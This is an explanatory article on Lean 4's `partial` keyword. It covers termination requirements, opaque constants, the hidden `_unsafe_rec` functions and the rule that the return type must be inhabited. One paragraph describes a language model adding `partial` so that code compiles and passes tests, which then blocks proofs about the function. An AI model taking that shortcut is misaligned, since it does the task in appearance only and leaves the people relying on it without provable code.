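# Partial definitions in Lean 4 and the theorems they block

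## What must a recursive function show before Lean accepts it?

Lean 4 is a functional programming language and a proof assistant, a tool for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer checks. Mathematicians use it to formalize theorems, and programmers use it to write ordinary software, including most of Lean itself. Some people write a program and then prove, in the same file, that it does what it should. Lean's reference manual covers programming and proving together because the tools that automate proofs are themselves Lean programs.

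A recursive function is one that calls itself, and functional programs use recursion for most of what other languages do with loops. Most programming languages accept any recursive function, including one that runs forever. Lean by default requires a justification, usually a proof that the function terminates, meaning that on every input it returns a result after finitely many steps. Putting the keyword `partial` before a definition removes this requirement. The function then runs as written, but Lean's logic keeps only its name and type, so almost nothing about its behaviour can be proved. This hardly matters for a throwaway script, but it can prevent a proof of correctness for a program that is supposed to have one.

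### Elaborator, kernel and compiler

Lean treats a statement as a type, so programs and proofs can share one language. `Nat` is the type of natural numbers, and 3 is a value of that type. The statement 2 + 2 = 4 is also a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type. A false statement such as 1 = 0 is a type with no values. Lean therefore checks a proof the same way it checks that a program's result has its declared type.

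The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how Lean's elaborator translates what the user writes into a much smaller core language. *Recursive Definitions in Lean* (Breitner, 2025) starts from the fact that this core language has no recursive definitions. It has recursors instead, one for each inductive type, which is a type whose values all come from a fixed list of constructors. For example, every natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. The recursor for `Nat` therefore takes a result for 0 and a rule for getting the result for n + 1 from the result for n, and it returns a function on all natural numbers. A function defined this way always terminates, so if the elaborator can rewrite a recursive function with recursors, the rewriting is itself the evidence of termination.

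Every definition and proof must pass the kernel, a small type checker for the core language. The kernel has no separate termination checker because the elaborator has already removed the recursion. Since the kernel rechecks the elaborator's output, a bug in the elaborator alone should not let a false theorem through. Independent versions of the kernel exist in Rust and Lean, so people can also check one against another.

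The compiler produces the running program from an earlier stage of the function than the kernel's version, with the recursion still in it, and translates that into C. The manual gives three reasons for this. It lets the compiler handle `partial` functions, it lets the compiler handle `unsafe` functions that bypass the kernel, and it can keep performance close to what the programmer expects, which a translation into recursors might not. Lean therefore holds two versions of a recursive function, one for proofs and one for running. For an ordinary function, the elaborator also proves equations that relate the version used for proofs to the programmer's original definition. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains that trusting a compiled program requires trusting the compiler in addition to the kernel, which is all a proof requires.

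### Two contradictions from free recursion

Suppose the kernel did accept every recursive definition, along with its defining equation. A programmer could then define a function f on the natural numbers by f(n) = f(n) + 1. As a program, this never returns. As an equation, it wrecks the logic in two lines:

```
f(0) = f(0) + 1      the definition, at n = 0
   0 = 1             subtract f(0) from both sides
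```

But 0 and 1 are different numbers, so `False` follows, and every other statement follows from `False`. A checked proof would then no longer show that its statement is true. Breitner's *Isabelle functions* uses nearly the same equation for Isabelle, another proof assistant, where a one-line proof shows that no such function exists. The contradiction doesn't depend on numbers. When Bradley (2025) asked a Lean forum *Why can't we reason about general recursion?*, Kyle Miller replied with a function `bad` on truth values, where `bad b` is the negation of `bad b`. Miller gave Lean the equation as an axiom and derived `False` in a few lines, because whichever truth value `bad true` has, the equation requires it to have the other one.

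Many endless loops cause no contradiction. For example, the equation g(n) = g(n) describes a program that never returns, but every function satisfies it. The equation for f causes a contradiction because no function satisfies it. This can't happen with a function that terminates on every input, because the values it returns satisfy its equation. Requiring termination is therefore stricter than consistency needs, and The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions* acknowledges that most useful recursive functions don't threaten soundness (the guarantee that Lean proves nothing false). It adds that infinite loops are usually mistakes anyway.

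The second contradiction needs no equation, only a type. `Empty` is a type with no values, so a value of `Empty` would be an impossibility, and Lean lets anyone who has one derive whatever they like. With free recursion, two lines would be enough to get one:

```
def loop (u : Unit) : Empty := loop u
theorem oops : 1 = 0 := nomatch loop ()
```

(`Unit` is a type with exactly one value, used here as a dummy input.) The first line declares that `loop` returns a value of type `Empty`, and its body calls `loop` again. If `loop` has the type it declares, then so does its body, so a type checker that ignores termination accepts the definition. The second line uses `nomatch` to do a case analysis with no cases, which is allowed because `Empty` has no values, and this gives a proof that 1 = 0.

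Ordinary-looking code can also cause such a loop. A 2024 post on Lean's blog, *Recursive definitions in Lean*, begins with a function `search` that tries one natural number after another until a test yields a value. It can find 11 as the square root of 121, but it would never return if the test never yielded a value. A programmer could then declare its result to have any type, including 1 = 0. Proofs can be circular even more directly. Notes on a talk by Breitner, *recursive definitions in lean*, contain a supposed proof of every proposition. The body of that proof is just its own name, and it would make 3 × 3 = 6 a theorem.

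### The ways to define a recursive function

Proofs about a function mostly work by unfolding, which means replacing the function's name by its body. The rule in The Lean Language Reference's *Definitions* is that a recursive function must either have a justification that Lean recognizes or stay opaque to the kernel, in which case the kernel never unfolds it. In practice a programmer has five options:

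- Structural recursion. Each recursive call takes a component of the original argument, as n is a component of n + 1. The elaborator translates the function into a recursor, and the kernel can unfold it by plain calculation.
- Well-founded recursion. Some measure of the arguments gets smaller at every call, in an ordering that allows no infinite descent. Unfolding then usually goes through an equation, which Lean proves automatically.
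- Partial fixpoints. For functions of certain shapes, Lean can prove that the defining equation has a solution even where the program might not terminate, and it makes the equation available in proofs.
- `partial`. The programmer gives no termination argument. The return type must have at least one value, and the kernel treats the function as an opaque constant, a name with a type and no body to look into.
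- `unsafe`. Even the condition on the return type goes, and the code may use operations that break the logic's assumptions, such as relabelling a value of one type as a value of another. In exchange, Lean bars the function from theorems, and any definition that refers to it must be `unsafe` as well.

The current manual lists a sixth kind, for predicates defined by recursion, which is used more for writing statements than for writing programs. If the programmer names no method, Lean tries structural recursion, then well-founded recursion, and rejects the definition if both fail. It uses the other methods only on request.

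The manual's standard illustration is a function that counts down from a number, so that 3 gives the list 2, 1, 0. Here is a version that passes:

```
def countdown (k : Nat) : List Nat :=
  match k with
  | 0     => []
  | j + 1 => j :: countdown j
```

The `match` splits k into its two possible forms. In the second, k is j + 1, the function puts j at the front of the list, and the recursive call is on j. That is a component of k, and structural recursion applies. The next version returns the same lists and fails:

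```
def countdown' (k : Nat) : List Nat :=
  if k == 0 then []
  else
    let j := k - 1
    j :: countdown' j
```

The function no longer pattern matches on k but tests it and subtracts from it, so Lean cannot use structural recursion. Lean then attempts well-founded recursion and fails to prove the goal k - 1 < k. The goal holds only when k is not 0, because subtraction on `Nat` stops at 0, so 0 - 1 is 0. The `else` branch does provide the fact that k is not 0, but only as a statement that the Boolean test `k == 0` is not true, which Lean's automation fails to use. With `=` in place of `==`, the `if` tests the proposition k = 0, and the automation completes the proof.

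The function that Lean rejects and the one it accepts differ by one character, and both terminate. The Lean Language Reference gives an even smaller example, in which `countdown` is restricted to structural recursion and may call itself on `j + 0` but not on `0 + j`. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second argument, so only `j + 0` reduces to `j`. A termination error is therefore weak evidence that a function loops, since it means that Lean didn't find a proof of termination.

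When Lean can't prove termination by itself, a hint is often enough. In the blog post, `search` counts up from `start` towards an upper bound called `to`. Neither number shrinks (`start` grows and `to` stays the same), so Lean reports that it can't find a decreasing measure. The gap between them does shrink, and Lean can complete the proof once the programmer adds the clause `termination_by to - start`. Other functions need more work, even when a reader can easily see that they terminate. One example in the manual applies a function throughout a tree whose nodes hold pairs of subtrees, using a programmer-defined pair type. The first attempt fails because nothing in the goal connects the subtree in the recursive call to the pair it came from. The programmer has to define membership in a pair, prove that a member is smaller than the pair, and pass the proof of membership along with each subtree.

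### Partial and total correctness

A termination proof shows that a function always returns, but its result may still be wrong. Computer scientists call a function partially correct if its result is right whenever it returns, and totally correct if it also always returns.

A function is partially correct if every result it returns meets its specification, and totally correct if it also always returns a result. A search for a number whose square is 121 might try 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds one. If it returns n, then n² = 121. The corresponding claim is also true of a search for a number whose square is 122, but only because that search never returns anything. Both searches are partially correct, but only the first is totally correct. A function that loops on every input is partially correct with respect to any specification, so it matters which kind of correctness a proof establishes.

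Partial correctness and termination can be proved in either order. Krauss, in *Partial and Nested Recursive Function Definitions in Higher-Order Logic*, built a tool for Isabelle that lets users prove partial correctness before they have settled termination. By default, Lean requires termination to be established first, when the function is defined, so a later theorem that the result is right on every input amounts to total correctness. Despite its name, the keyword `partial` does not give the programmer partial correctness instead, because even a proof about only the cases where the function returns would normally have to unfold the function, and the kernel will not do that.

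### Why people reach for `partial`

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of work on formally verified software, lists totality and termination as two hurdles for new users of proof assistants. A Lean tutorial, *Termination and Well-Founded Recursion*, says the error message seldom helps people seeing it for the first time. By contrast, marking a function `partial` takes one word, and is a sensible choice for someone who only wants to run the program.

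The blog series *Advent of Code 2025 in Lean 4* (2025) has a typical case. It solves a programming puzzle with a function that removes rolls from a map, round after round, until no more can be removed. Each round leaves fewer rolls on a finite map, so the process must end. Lean could not prove this automatically, so the series marks the function `partial`, which was acceptable because nobody was going to prove theorems about the puzzle.

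Some functions have no termination proof because they can run forever. Lean's official textbook, *Functional Programming in Lean*, builds a small version of the Unix utility `cat` with a function, `dump`, that copies an input stream to the output one block at a time until the input runs out. Input from a source such as `/dev/random` never runs out, so the textbook marks `dump` as `partial`. On the Lean forum, Christiaens (2025) reported a termination error when trying to define an endless stream of one constant value. One reply suggested adding `partial` if proofs were of no interest.

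A language model writing Lean code can run into the same error and remove it the same way. If it is told to produce a file that compiles and a program that passes some tests, adding `partial` is an easy edit that helps with both, because the termination error disappears and the program runs. The edit causes a problem later, when someone tries to prove a theorem about that function.

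## What does Lean do with a definition marked partial?

The Lean Language Reference illustrates partial definitions with `nextPrime`, a function that looks for the first prime after a given number. With different variable names, it looks like this:

```
partial def nextPrime (k : Nat) : Nat :=
  let candidate := k + 1
  if isPrime candidate then candidate else nextPrime candidate
```

Here `isPrime` is an ordinary function that tries possible divisors from 2 upwards. Given 7, `nextPrime` tests 8, 9 and 10, rejects them, and returns 11. Its argument grows at every call, so there is no obvious decreasing measure for Lean to use. The function always returns, because there is always a larger prime, but proving termination from that fact takes some work, so the manual uses `partial` instead.

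The code also wrongly treats 1 as prime. `isPrime 1` is true because there are no divisors to try, so `nextPrime 0` returns 1. Someone trying to prove that `nextPrime` always returns a prime would normally find this bug, but `partial` blocks the proof before they reach it.

### From source code to opaque constant

Lean first elaborates `nextPrime` as if the core language allowed recursion. The elaborator fills in whatever the programmer left implicit and replaces any pattern matching with auxiliary functions. The result, called a pre-definition, is written in the core language except that it may still call itself. Every recursive function goes through this stage, whether or not it is marked `partial`.

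Lean then chooses how to justify the recursion. In *Manual derecursification of PreDefinition*, forum user nrs (2025) traced this choice through Lean's source code. The function that makes it, `addPreDefinitions`, handles non-recursive definitions first, then `unsafe` ones, then `partial` ones, and only then tries structural and well-founded recursion. So if a definition is marked `partial`, Lean never looks for a termination proof, however easy it would be to find. Adding `partial` to the first `countdown` from the previous section makes the function opaque, although Lean would have accepted the same code without the keyword and allowed proofs about it.

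For `nextPrime`, the kernel now has four things to check:

- `Nat → Nat` is a well-formed type.
- It is a function type.
- The return type, `Nat`, has at least one value. (This keeps out functions like `loop`, which claimed to return a value of `Empty`.)
- The body would have the right type if Lean had recursive definitions.

The kernel can do the last check even though its language has no recursion. It assumes that `nextPrime` has type `Nat → Nat` while it checks the body. The `else` branch applies `nextPrime` to a natural number, so it has type `Nat`, like the other branch. The check doesn't depend on whether the call ever returns. Other functional languages type check recursion the same way. The check still catches ordinary mistakes, so Lean would reject the definition if the `else` branch produced a string.

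After these checks the kernel discards the body, leaving only an opaque constant in the logic, with the name `nextPrime` and the type `Nat → Nat`. In the forum thread that Bradley started, Kyle Miller explained that Lean has eight kinds of constant, including opaque constants, axioms, definitions and theorems, and can't convert one kind into another. Someone who later finds a termination proof for `nextPrime` therefore can't attach it to the existing function and has to define a new one.

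The compiler works from the pre-definition, which still contains the recursive call, so `#eval nextPrime 7` runs the function and prints 11. `#reduce nextPrime 7` instead simplifies the expression by the rules of the logic, and returns `nextPrime 7` unchanged because there is nothing to replace the name with.

In *Usage of partial functions in total function*, a forum thread started by Reddy (2024), James Gallicchio called running code and calculating in the kernel "essentially completely disjoint modes of computation". Running code is much faster, but the kernel can calculate with unknowns. For example, it can work out that x + 2 + 3 and x + 5 are the same function of x without the actual number that a running program would need. A theorem about every n needs this kind of calculation, but the kernel can't unfold a definition marked `partial`.

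### The hidden second function

An older page of Lean's documentation, *Significant changes from Lean 3*, gives what looks like a different account. It describes two declarations. Lean generates an auxiliary `unsafe` function that contains the recursion, and then defines an opaque constant that the auxiliary function implements. This description goes back to the early days of Lean 4, since a reply to Rossel (2021), in *Understanding partial*, already quotes it. A programmer could write much the same thing by hand:

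```
unsafe def nextPrimeImpl (k : Nat) : Nat :=
  let candidate := k + 1
  if isPrime candidate then candidate else nextPrimeImpl candidate

@[implemented_by nextPrimeImpl]
opaque nextPrime (k : Nat) : Nat
```

The last line declares a name and a type without a body. The attribute above it, `implemented_by`, makes the compiler run `nextPrimeImpl` wherever a program calls `nextPrime`. The keyword `partial` is a little stricter than this handwritten version, because it doesn't let the body use unsafe operations such as reading memory addresses.

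For a `partial` definition, the current manual (version 4.32.0) describes a body that the kernel checks and then discards, and code that the compiler generates from the pre-definition. The Lean Language Reference for version 4.22.0 already described the same two phases. The current manual's account doesn't mention an auxiliary function. On a quick reading, it conflicts with the account that does, in which the body is kept under another name instead of being discarded.

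The current manual and the older page are compatible, because the manual describes how the logic treats `nextPrime` and the older page describes where Lean keeps the function's body. Lean's API documentation, as of October 2025, includes a function that names an auxiliary definition by adding `_unsafe_rec` to the original name. In August 2025, Miller explained to Auguste Poiroux in *Generated definition can #reduce but not #eval*, a forum thread started by de Medeiros (2025), that for a recursive function `f`, `f._unsafe_rec` is a separate declaration, which the kernel has checked and the compiler compiles. So the body of `nextPrime` is in `nextPrime._unsafe_rec` and no longer in the constant `nextPrime`.

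The kernel accepts mutually recursive definitions only if they are labelled `partial` or `unsafe`, and it keeps definitions with either label out of proofs. Breitner (2023), in *How is Nat.below and Nat.brecOn compiled*, traced this condition to the C++ part of Lean. Tools that recheck a finished file can skip these definitions. *Unsafe declarations*, a chapter of the guide to the kernel, notes that Lean doesn't export `unsafe` declarations to outside checkers.

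According to the API documentation, Lean also generates these auxiliary functions for regular recursive definitions, because they make performance predictable. `countdown` therefore has a `countdown._unsafe_rec` too. The elaborator also builds a version of `countdown` out of recursors and proves equations about it. Lean does neither for a `partial` definition, so the keyword only removes the version that proofs would use and gives the running program nothing that other recursive functions lack.

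Lean uses the suffix internally, and its details may change. In *Core.transform vs Expr.replace usage in new codegen*, Dima (2025) lists removing it from function names among the first things Lean's new compiler does. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists no breaking changes to `partial`.

The older page also explains why the developers chose this design. They were writing Lean in Lean, and they needed general recursion before they had well-founded recursion or even the tactic framework, which people use to write most proofs. They also wanted these functions to run as fast as those in a mainstream functional language such as OCaml. An auxiliary function and an opaque constant met both needs and were simple to implement. The page says that Isabelle lets users prove things about partial functions, and that Lean's users could build something similar themselves.

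### `partial` and the keywords it resembles

Several other keywords also restrict either what a program can run or what a proof can use:

| Keyword | Does it run? | Can a proof unfold it? | Do callers need the same mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `partial` | Yes, possibly forever | No | No |
| `unsafe` | Yes, possibly forever | No, and a theorem can't even mention it | Yes |
| `opaque` | Yes, if it has a usable body or replacement code | No | No |
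| `noncomputable` | No | Yes | Yes, if Lean would otherwise compile them |
| `irreducible` | Yes | Not by default, but a proof can override this | No |

A plain `opaque` declaration is the closest equivalent to `partial`, and it needs no recursion. After `opaque x : Nat := 1`, running `x` gives 1, but Lean rejects the obvious proof that x = 1. Proofs can use only an opaque constant's name and type, so in a proof it behaves much like an axiom. But Lean accepts an axiom of any type, including a false statement, while it accepts an opaque constant only if its type has a value.

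`unsafe` removes that requirement, so Lean accepts even `unsafe def unsound : False := unsound`. This is harmless only because theorems and ordinary functions can't use it. Inoue (2024), in *functions that call partial functions not have to be partial*, describes a Fibonacci function that prints a memory address for debugging, which the kernel rejects because it uses an `unsafe` operation. Miller replies by hiding the operation behind an opaque constant, so that the function doesn't have to be marked `unsafe`. Lean can then prove that the function equals the version without the debugging line.

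`noncomputable` is close to the reverse of `partial`. Proofs can unfold the definition, but there is no code to run. Bradley used it for a question about the Collatz process, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. The function returns a number of steps that leads from n to 1, or `none` if no such number exists. Its definition depends on whether the number exists and doesn't search for it, so Lean can't run the function. Bradley could still prove that it gives `none` for 0, since halving 0 gives 0 again. A `partial` function that followed the process from 0 would loop forever, and nobody could prove in Lean that it does.

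The `noncomputable` mark spreads from a definition to its callers because the compiler can't generate code for a function if it has no code for something the function calls. The error message suggests adding `noncomputable` to the caller.

`irreducible` is the easiest to confuse with `partial` when a proof is stuck, because in both cases a function won't unfold. But `irreducible` only affects the elaborator and its tactics and, according to Lean's API documentation, not the kernel. Lean applies it by default to functions that use well-founded recursion. In one of the manual's examples, `tally` is an irreducible synonym for addition. The tactic `rfl`, which tries to prove equality by calculation, fails on `tally x y = x + y`, but the simplifier succeeds when told to unfold `tally`. No such instruction helps with `nextPrime`, because the kernel has no body for it.

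### Ordinary functions that run forever

Inoue's question was why a caller of a partial definition doesn't need the keyword too. The example was as small as possible:

```
partial def foo (x : Nat) : Nat := foo x
def bar (x : Nat) := foo x
```

`foo` never returns, so `bar` never returns either, yet Lean accepts `bar` as an ordinary definition. Mario Carneiro, who wrote a thesis on Lean's type theory, replied that the name `partial` is "a bit of a misnomer". The keyword prevents proofs from unfolding `foo`, but Lean doesn't use it to track which functions might fail to terminate.

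This is harmless to the logic for two reasons, which the Lean developer Henrik Böving gave in Reddy's thread. Nobody can prove in Lean that `bar` loops, because `foo` is opaque. Nobody can derive a contradiction from the supposed return value of `foo` either, because its type already has values. In the logic, `foo` is some function from numbers to numbers, and therefore so is `bar`.

An accepted `def` may still run forever, because Lean's termination check covers the recursion in the function itself and not what happens inside the functions it calls. Reddy noticed this in *Functional Programming in Lean*, where `dump`, the function that copies an input stream, is marked `partial` and its caller `process` isn't. The textbook explains that `process` works through a finite list of files and so doesn't introduce any non-termination. That is correct, but if one of the inputs is `/dev/random`,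 `process` never finishes, because `dump` never finishes copying it.

The partial definition may also be somewhere the programmer never looks. Boisgérault (2025), in *Absence of termination not detected with Id.run do*, expected Lean to complain about a function like this one:

```
def loop : Nat := Id.run do
  let mut total := 0
  while true do
    total := total + 1
  return total
```

In August 2025, a programmer could write a `while` loop without the keyword `partial`, because Lean translated every such loop into a call to a library function, `Lean.Loop.forIn.loop`, that was itself `partial`. Robin Arnez pointed to `#print opaques`, a command from the Batteries library that lists every opaque or partial definition a function depends on. The list also includes functions that are opaque for other reasons, such as the one that gets the standard output stream. To tell the partial definitions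 from the others, Arnez suggested checking whether a version with the `_unsafe_rec` suffix exists.

A function that calls a non-terminating one doesn't always hang. In the same thread, Miller added a function that computes `loop`, ignores the result and returns 0. It returned 0 at once, because the compiler may assume that pure functions terminate and can drop a call whose result is unused. The runtime behaviour of an infinite loop in this kind of code is therefore not fully predictable.

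Inoue mentioned Koka, a language that reportedly records in a function's type whether it might fail to terminate. Böving answered that Lean could make `partial` spread to callers, but that the developers had decided against it. One benefit of that decision is that people can still prove things about functions that call partial ones, as long as the proof doesn't depend on what the partial function does. Böving also pointed out that a spreading mark wouldn't guarantee termination, since anyone can build the equivalent of a partial definition by hand from `unsafe`, `opaque` and `implemented_by`. That argument seems weaker than the first, because a mark that people can evade on purpose would still have warned Boisgérault, who wasn't trying to evade it.

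### When Lean ignores the keyword

Having read Carneiro's explanation, Inoue tested it on a definition with no recursion:

```
partial def foo : Nat := 123
```

In June 2024, Carneiro concluded that Lean ignores `partial` on definitions that aren't recursive. `#reduce foo` gave 123, whereas it would have given back `foo` if `partial` had made the definition opaque. A string declared `opaque`, tested alongside it, did not unfold. Bradley reported the same behaviour in January 2025, with a proof by `rfl` that a constant marked `partial` equals 3.

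As nrs found, Lean handles non-recursive definitions before it looks for the `partial` keyword, so `foo` becomes an ordinary definition. This order also explains why Lean accepts `foo` even though the manual restricts `partial` to functions and 123 is not a function. Inoue suggested that Lean should report an error in such cases, and Damiano Testa half-jokingly proposed a linter, a tool that warns about questionable code, for unused `partial` keywords.

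The quirk probably still exists. The manual for 4.32.0 doesn't mention it, but the list of breaking changes for 4.34.0 doesn't include its removal. Anyone can test their own version by adding `example : foo = 123 := rfl` below the definition. If Lean accepts that line, it has ignored the keyword.

The same rule should matter for a common way of writing loops, in which a partial function only starts a local helper that calls itself. Lean lifts local helpers out into separate definitions and processes the recursive ones separately from the rest. An error message reported by Ayhon (2025), in *let rec in partial definition does not inherit Inhabitted α*, shows this. The programmer marked `foo` as partial, and the error referred to a partial definition called `foo.go`. In such code the outer function isn't recursive itself, so it should unfold normally, and a proof would get one step further before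 reaching the opaque helper.

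## Why must the return type have at least one value?

Lean rejects this definition:

```
partial def notgood (n : Nat) : Empty := notgood (n + 1)
```

The error is that Lean could not prove the type `Nat → Empty` is nonempty. Aaron Liu used this example in *Lean cannot prove `partial def` inhabitable*, a forum thread started by Kitsune-Violet (2025). Kitsune-Violet had got the same error for a function in a parser, and asked why a default value should matter to a function that never uses it.

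### How an opaque constant could prove `False`

Suppose Lean accepted `notgood`. A contradiction would follow in four steps:

1. The kernel keeps a constant called `notgood` with the type `Nat → Empty`.
2. Theorems may mention partial definitions, so a proof may contain `notgood 0`.
3. `notgood 0` has the type `Empty`.
4. `Empty` has no values, so anything follows from a value of `Empty`, including `False`.

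This is how `loop` led to a proof of 1 = 0 in the first section. No step unfolds or runs `notgood`, so making it opaque doesn't help. The Lean Language Reference makes the same point about a function of type `Unit → Empty`, which would prove `False` "even if it does not reduce". The argument fails at step 2 for an `unsafe` function, because theorems can't refer to it. Theorems can refer to partial definitions, so Lean has to stop the argument at step 1.

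Requiring the return type to have a value is enough to prevent a partial definition from making Lean inconsistent. A proof that uses `nextPrime`, the manual's function that looks for the next prime, can rely only on its type, `Nat → Nat`, because the kernel never unfolds the constant. The proof would therefore still check if `nextPrime` were replaced throughout with the function that always returns 0. If the original proof proved `False`, the new one would prove `False` without `nextPrime`, so Lean must have been inconsistent before `nextPrime` was defined. This argument fails for `notgood` because there is no function from `Nat` to `Empty` to replace it.

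In *failed to compile*, a thread started by JJ (2025), Kyle Miller explained that a value of `foo n` is evidence that the return type is nonempty, and that Lean requires a proof of this in advance so that the evidence "is not new information". Lean doesn't require such a proof for axioms, but according to The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, it tracks which axioms each proof depends on so that people can audit them. An opaque constant wouldn't appear in that audit, which is a good reason for the stricter rule.

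### Inhabited and Nonempty

Lean has two type classes for recording that a type has at least one value. A type class is an interface that a type can implement. An implementation is called an instance, and Lean searches for instances automatically.

An instance of `Inhabited α` supplies a particular value of α, called `default`, which is 0 for `Nat`. An instance of `Nonempty α` is only a proof that some value exists. Any `Inhabited` instance gives a `Nonempty` one, but getting a value from `Nonempty` requires the axiom of choice, and a running program can't use the result. Code that needs a fallback value, for instance when it reads past the end of an array, therefore needs `Inhabited`.

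A partial definition can use either. It doesn't matter which value justifies the constant, because the compiled program doesn't run that value and proofs can't unfold it. Kitsune-Violet asked whether it would be enough to show that nobody can disprove the existence of a value, which in Lean means giving a function of type `(MyType → Empty) → Empty`. Liu replied that classical logic turns such a function into a proof of `Nonempty MyType`, so a proof by contradiction is enough, even if it doesn't identify a value.

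### How Lean looks for a value

The kernel checks the value but doesn't search for it. The search belongs to the elaborator, in a function that Lean's API documentation lists as `mkInhabitantFor`. It has three ways to succeed:

- A parameter may already have the right type. A partial function from α to α is acceptable for any α, even an empty one, because a function that returns its argument has that type.
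- Lean may find an `Inhabited` or `Nonempty` instance for the return type, often by combining several. Lean's *Instance Synthesis* traces such a search for `Nat ⊕ Empty`, whose values come from either `Nat` or `Empty`. It has values because `Nat` does.
- The return type may be another name for a type that has an instance. After `def Score := Nat`, Lean can unfold `Score` and use the instance for `Nat`.

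The first case shows that Lean requires a value of the whole function type, which the arguments can help provide. The summary "the return type must have a value" is therefore slightly too strict.

Older versions of Lean made less use of a function's arguments when looking for a value of its return type. Gallicchio (2023), in *when args argue inhabited*, had a function that took a value `base` of type γ and returned something of type `m γ`, where `m` is a monad, a type of computations that may have effects such as failing or reading input. Every monad has an operation `pure`, which turns an ordinary value into a computation that returns it. So `pure base` was a value of the right type, but Lean didn't find it. Gabriel Ebner suggested a general `Nonempty` instance instead, using a computation in this particular monad that always fails.

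According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.14.0* (2024), Lean began to unfold the return type and to turn parameters into temporary `Inhabited` instances. With the second change, `base` provides a value of type γ, and an existing instance for monads covers `m γ`, so Gallicchio's original code should now compile.

The search doesn't check whether any of a type's constructors could produce a value. JJ added a constructor with no arguments to the return type, which gave it an obvious value, but still got the same error.

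### Types with values that Lean doesn't find

`notgood` deserves its error. In most of the cases people bring to the forum, a value does exist and Lean needs to be told about it. Goens (2022), in *partial recursive def*, reduced one to a few lines:

```
inductive Bar
  | bar1
  | bar2 (b : Bar)

inductive Foo
  | foo1
  | foo2 (a : Foo)

partial def footobar (x : Foo) : Bar :=
  match x with
  | .foo1   => .bar1
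  | .foo2 y => footobar y
```

`Bar` has the value `bar1`, but no instance records this. Henrik Böving's fix was to add `deriving Inhabited` to the definition of `Bar`, which makes Lean construct the instance. Lean also accepts this small example without `partial`, since the function plainly terminates, but the real code behind it was harder. In JJ's similar case, the function evaluated expressions to a type called `Value`, and the fix was a two-line instance naming one value of that type.

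Local helpers can cause a more confusing version of the error. Ayhon's function had the missing instance in plain sight:

```
partial def foo {α} [Inhabited α] :=
  let rec go : α := go
  go
```

The square brackets require α to have an `Inhabited` instance, but Lean still reported that it could not prove the type of `foo.go` nonempty, and printed that type as `{α : Sort u_1} → α`. When Lean lifts `go` out of `foo`, it adds parameters only for the outer variables that `go` uses. `go` uses α but not the instance, so the lifted version would have to return a value of every type, including `Empty`, and Lean is right to reject it. Writing `[Inhabited α]` again on `go` fixes the error.

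Dorais (2023) reports this problem in *Bug with partial def?*. The function `test` retried a computation `q` of type `m β` until it succeeded, then returned the result paired with a dummy value. Its return type was `m (Unit × β)`. Lean rejected the function but accepted a version with `Option β` in place of `β`. `Option β` always contains `none`, whereas `β` might be empty, in which case `q` could only fail.

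Dorais correctly objected that β shouldn't need a value. Running `q` once and pairing its result with the dummy is a computation of type `m (Unit × β)`, even if β is empty. Mac Malone explained that Lean couldn't infer this by itself because the evidence comes from evaluating an argument. Dorais built the computation by hand and registered it as an instance, but still got the error, because the loop was a local helper that didn't capture the outer instance. The instance had to be repeated inside the loop. Dorais found this by accident after spending hours looking for some other missing instance, and filed a bug report. Malone thought the rule about helpers was probably deliberate. The changes in 4.14.0 don't obviously help here, because `q` supplies a value of type `m β`, not β.

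Kitsune-Violet's parser has the same structure. `Parser.least_until` reads items until it reaches an end marker, then returns the list of items and the result of parsing the marker. Lean rejected it but accepted `Parser.most`, which returns only a list. The return types explain the difference. A list type always contains the empty list, but the type of the marker's result might have no values. Kitsune-Violet had suspected the operators in the two function bodies.

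Lean would have accepted the definition if that type were required to be inhabited, but Kitsune-Violet worried that every caller would then have to meet the same requirement. Dorais's method should avoid this because the function takes the end marker's parser as an argument. Running that parser and pairing its result with an empty list gives a value of the return type.

Sometimes the practical choice is to pass the requirement on to the function's callers. In *Failed to compile partial definition*, nrs (2024) was building trees of a type `WType F`, where `F` describes which nodes are possible. If every node must have a child, the type is empty because there are no finite trees. The function's arguments ruled this out by providing a node with no children, and nrs wrote an instance for the entire function type, but Lean still reported the error. Matt Diamond suggested adding `[Nonempty (WType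 F)]` to the function's assumptions "if you want to push the problem upward", and this worked.

### Why the function's body doesn't count as evidence

Kitsune-Violet complained of getting the error despite "seemingly inhabiting the type", since the function's body constructed a result. Liu answered that this was circular, because the body refers to the function whose existence is in question. The body of `notgood` has type `Empty` only if we assume that `notgood` exists.

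JJ had a better version of the objection. Nearly every branch of JJ's evaluator returned a newly constructed `Value`, so perhaps that should count for something. Liu replied with a function that constructs something at every call:

```
inductive InfiniteList (α : Type)
  | cons (head : α) (tail : InfiniteList α)

partial def natsFrom (k : Nat) : InfiniteList Nat :=
  .cons k (natsFrom (k + 1))
```

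Every constructor of `InfiniteList` needs an existing `InfiniteList`, so there is no way to make the first one. Lean accepts the type, but a short induction proves that it has no values. If Lean also accepted `natsFrom`, applying that proof to `natsFrom 0` would prove `False`.

Haskell computes lists only as far as a program needs them, so its equivalent of `natsFrom` is a valid infinite list. Kitsune-Violet had something like this in mind, and considered even `notgood` to have a value, "bottom", which stands for a computation that never returns. Lean can't have such a value because bottom belongs to every type, and in a language whose statements are types, it would prove every statement.

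What about a branch with no recursive call? The first branch of `footobar` simply returns `bar1`, and there is nothing circular about that. But a branch can depend on what it was given:

```
partial def f : Option Empty → Empty
  | some e => e
  | none   => f none
```

The first branch isn't recursive, but it can return a value of `Empty` only if it is given one. No function of this type exists, because it would have to return a value of `Empty` for `none`. Lean doesn't look in the body for a value of the return type, though in principle it could look for branches like the one in `footobar`, whose result doesn't depend on the input. The programmer therefore has to supply the value separately, and `deriving Inhabited` does this for `Bar`.

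### The value Lean finds is not the program's result

Once Lean has found a value, it stores that value in the opaque constant as what Liu called a "dummy inhabitant", but the compiler uses the programmer's code. For `nextPrime`, the dummy could be the function that returns its argument unchanged or the function that always returns 0. With either dummy, the program returns 11 for the input 7.

If proofs could depend on the dummy's value, then with the first choice one could prove `nextPrime 7 = 7`, which is false of the program. Opacity prevents this. Early in Lean 4's development, Lau (2021) asked in *arbitrary is a constant* why `arbitrary`, then Lean's name for an unspecified value of an inhabited type, was opaque. Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean project, explained that opacity keeps proofs from depending on the actual default value.

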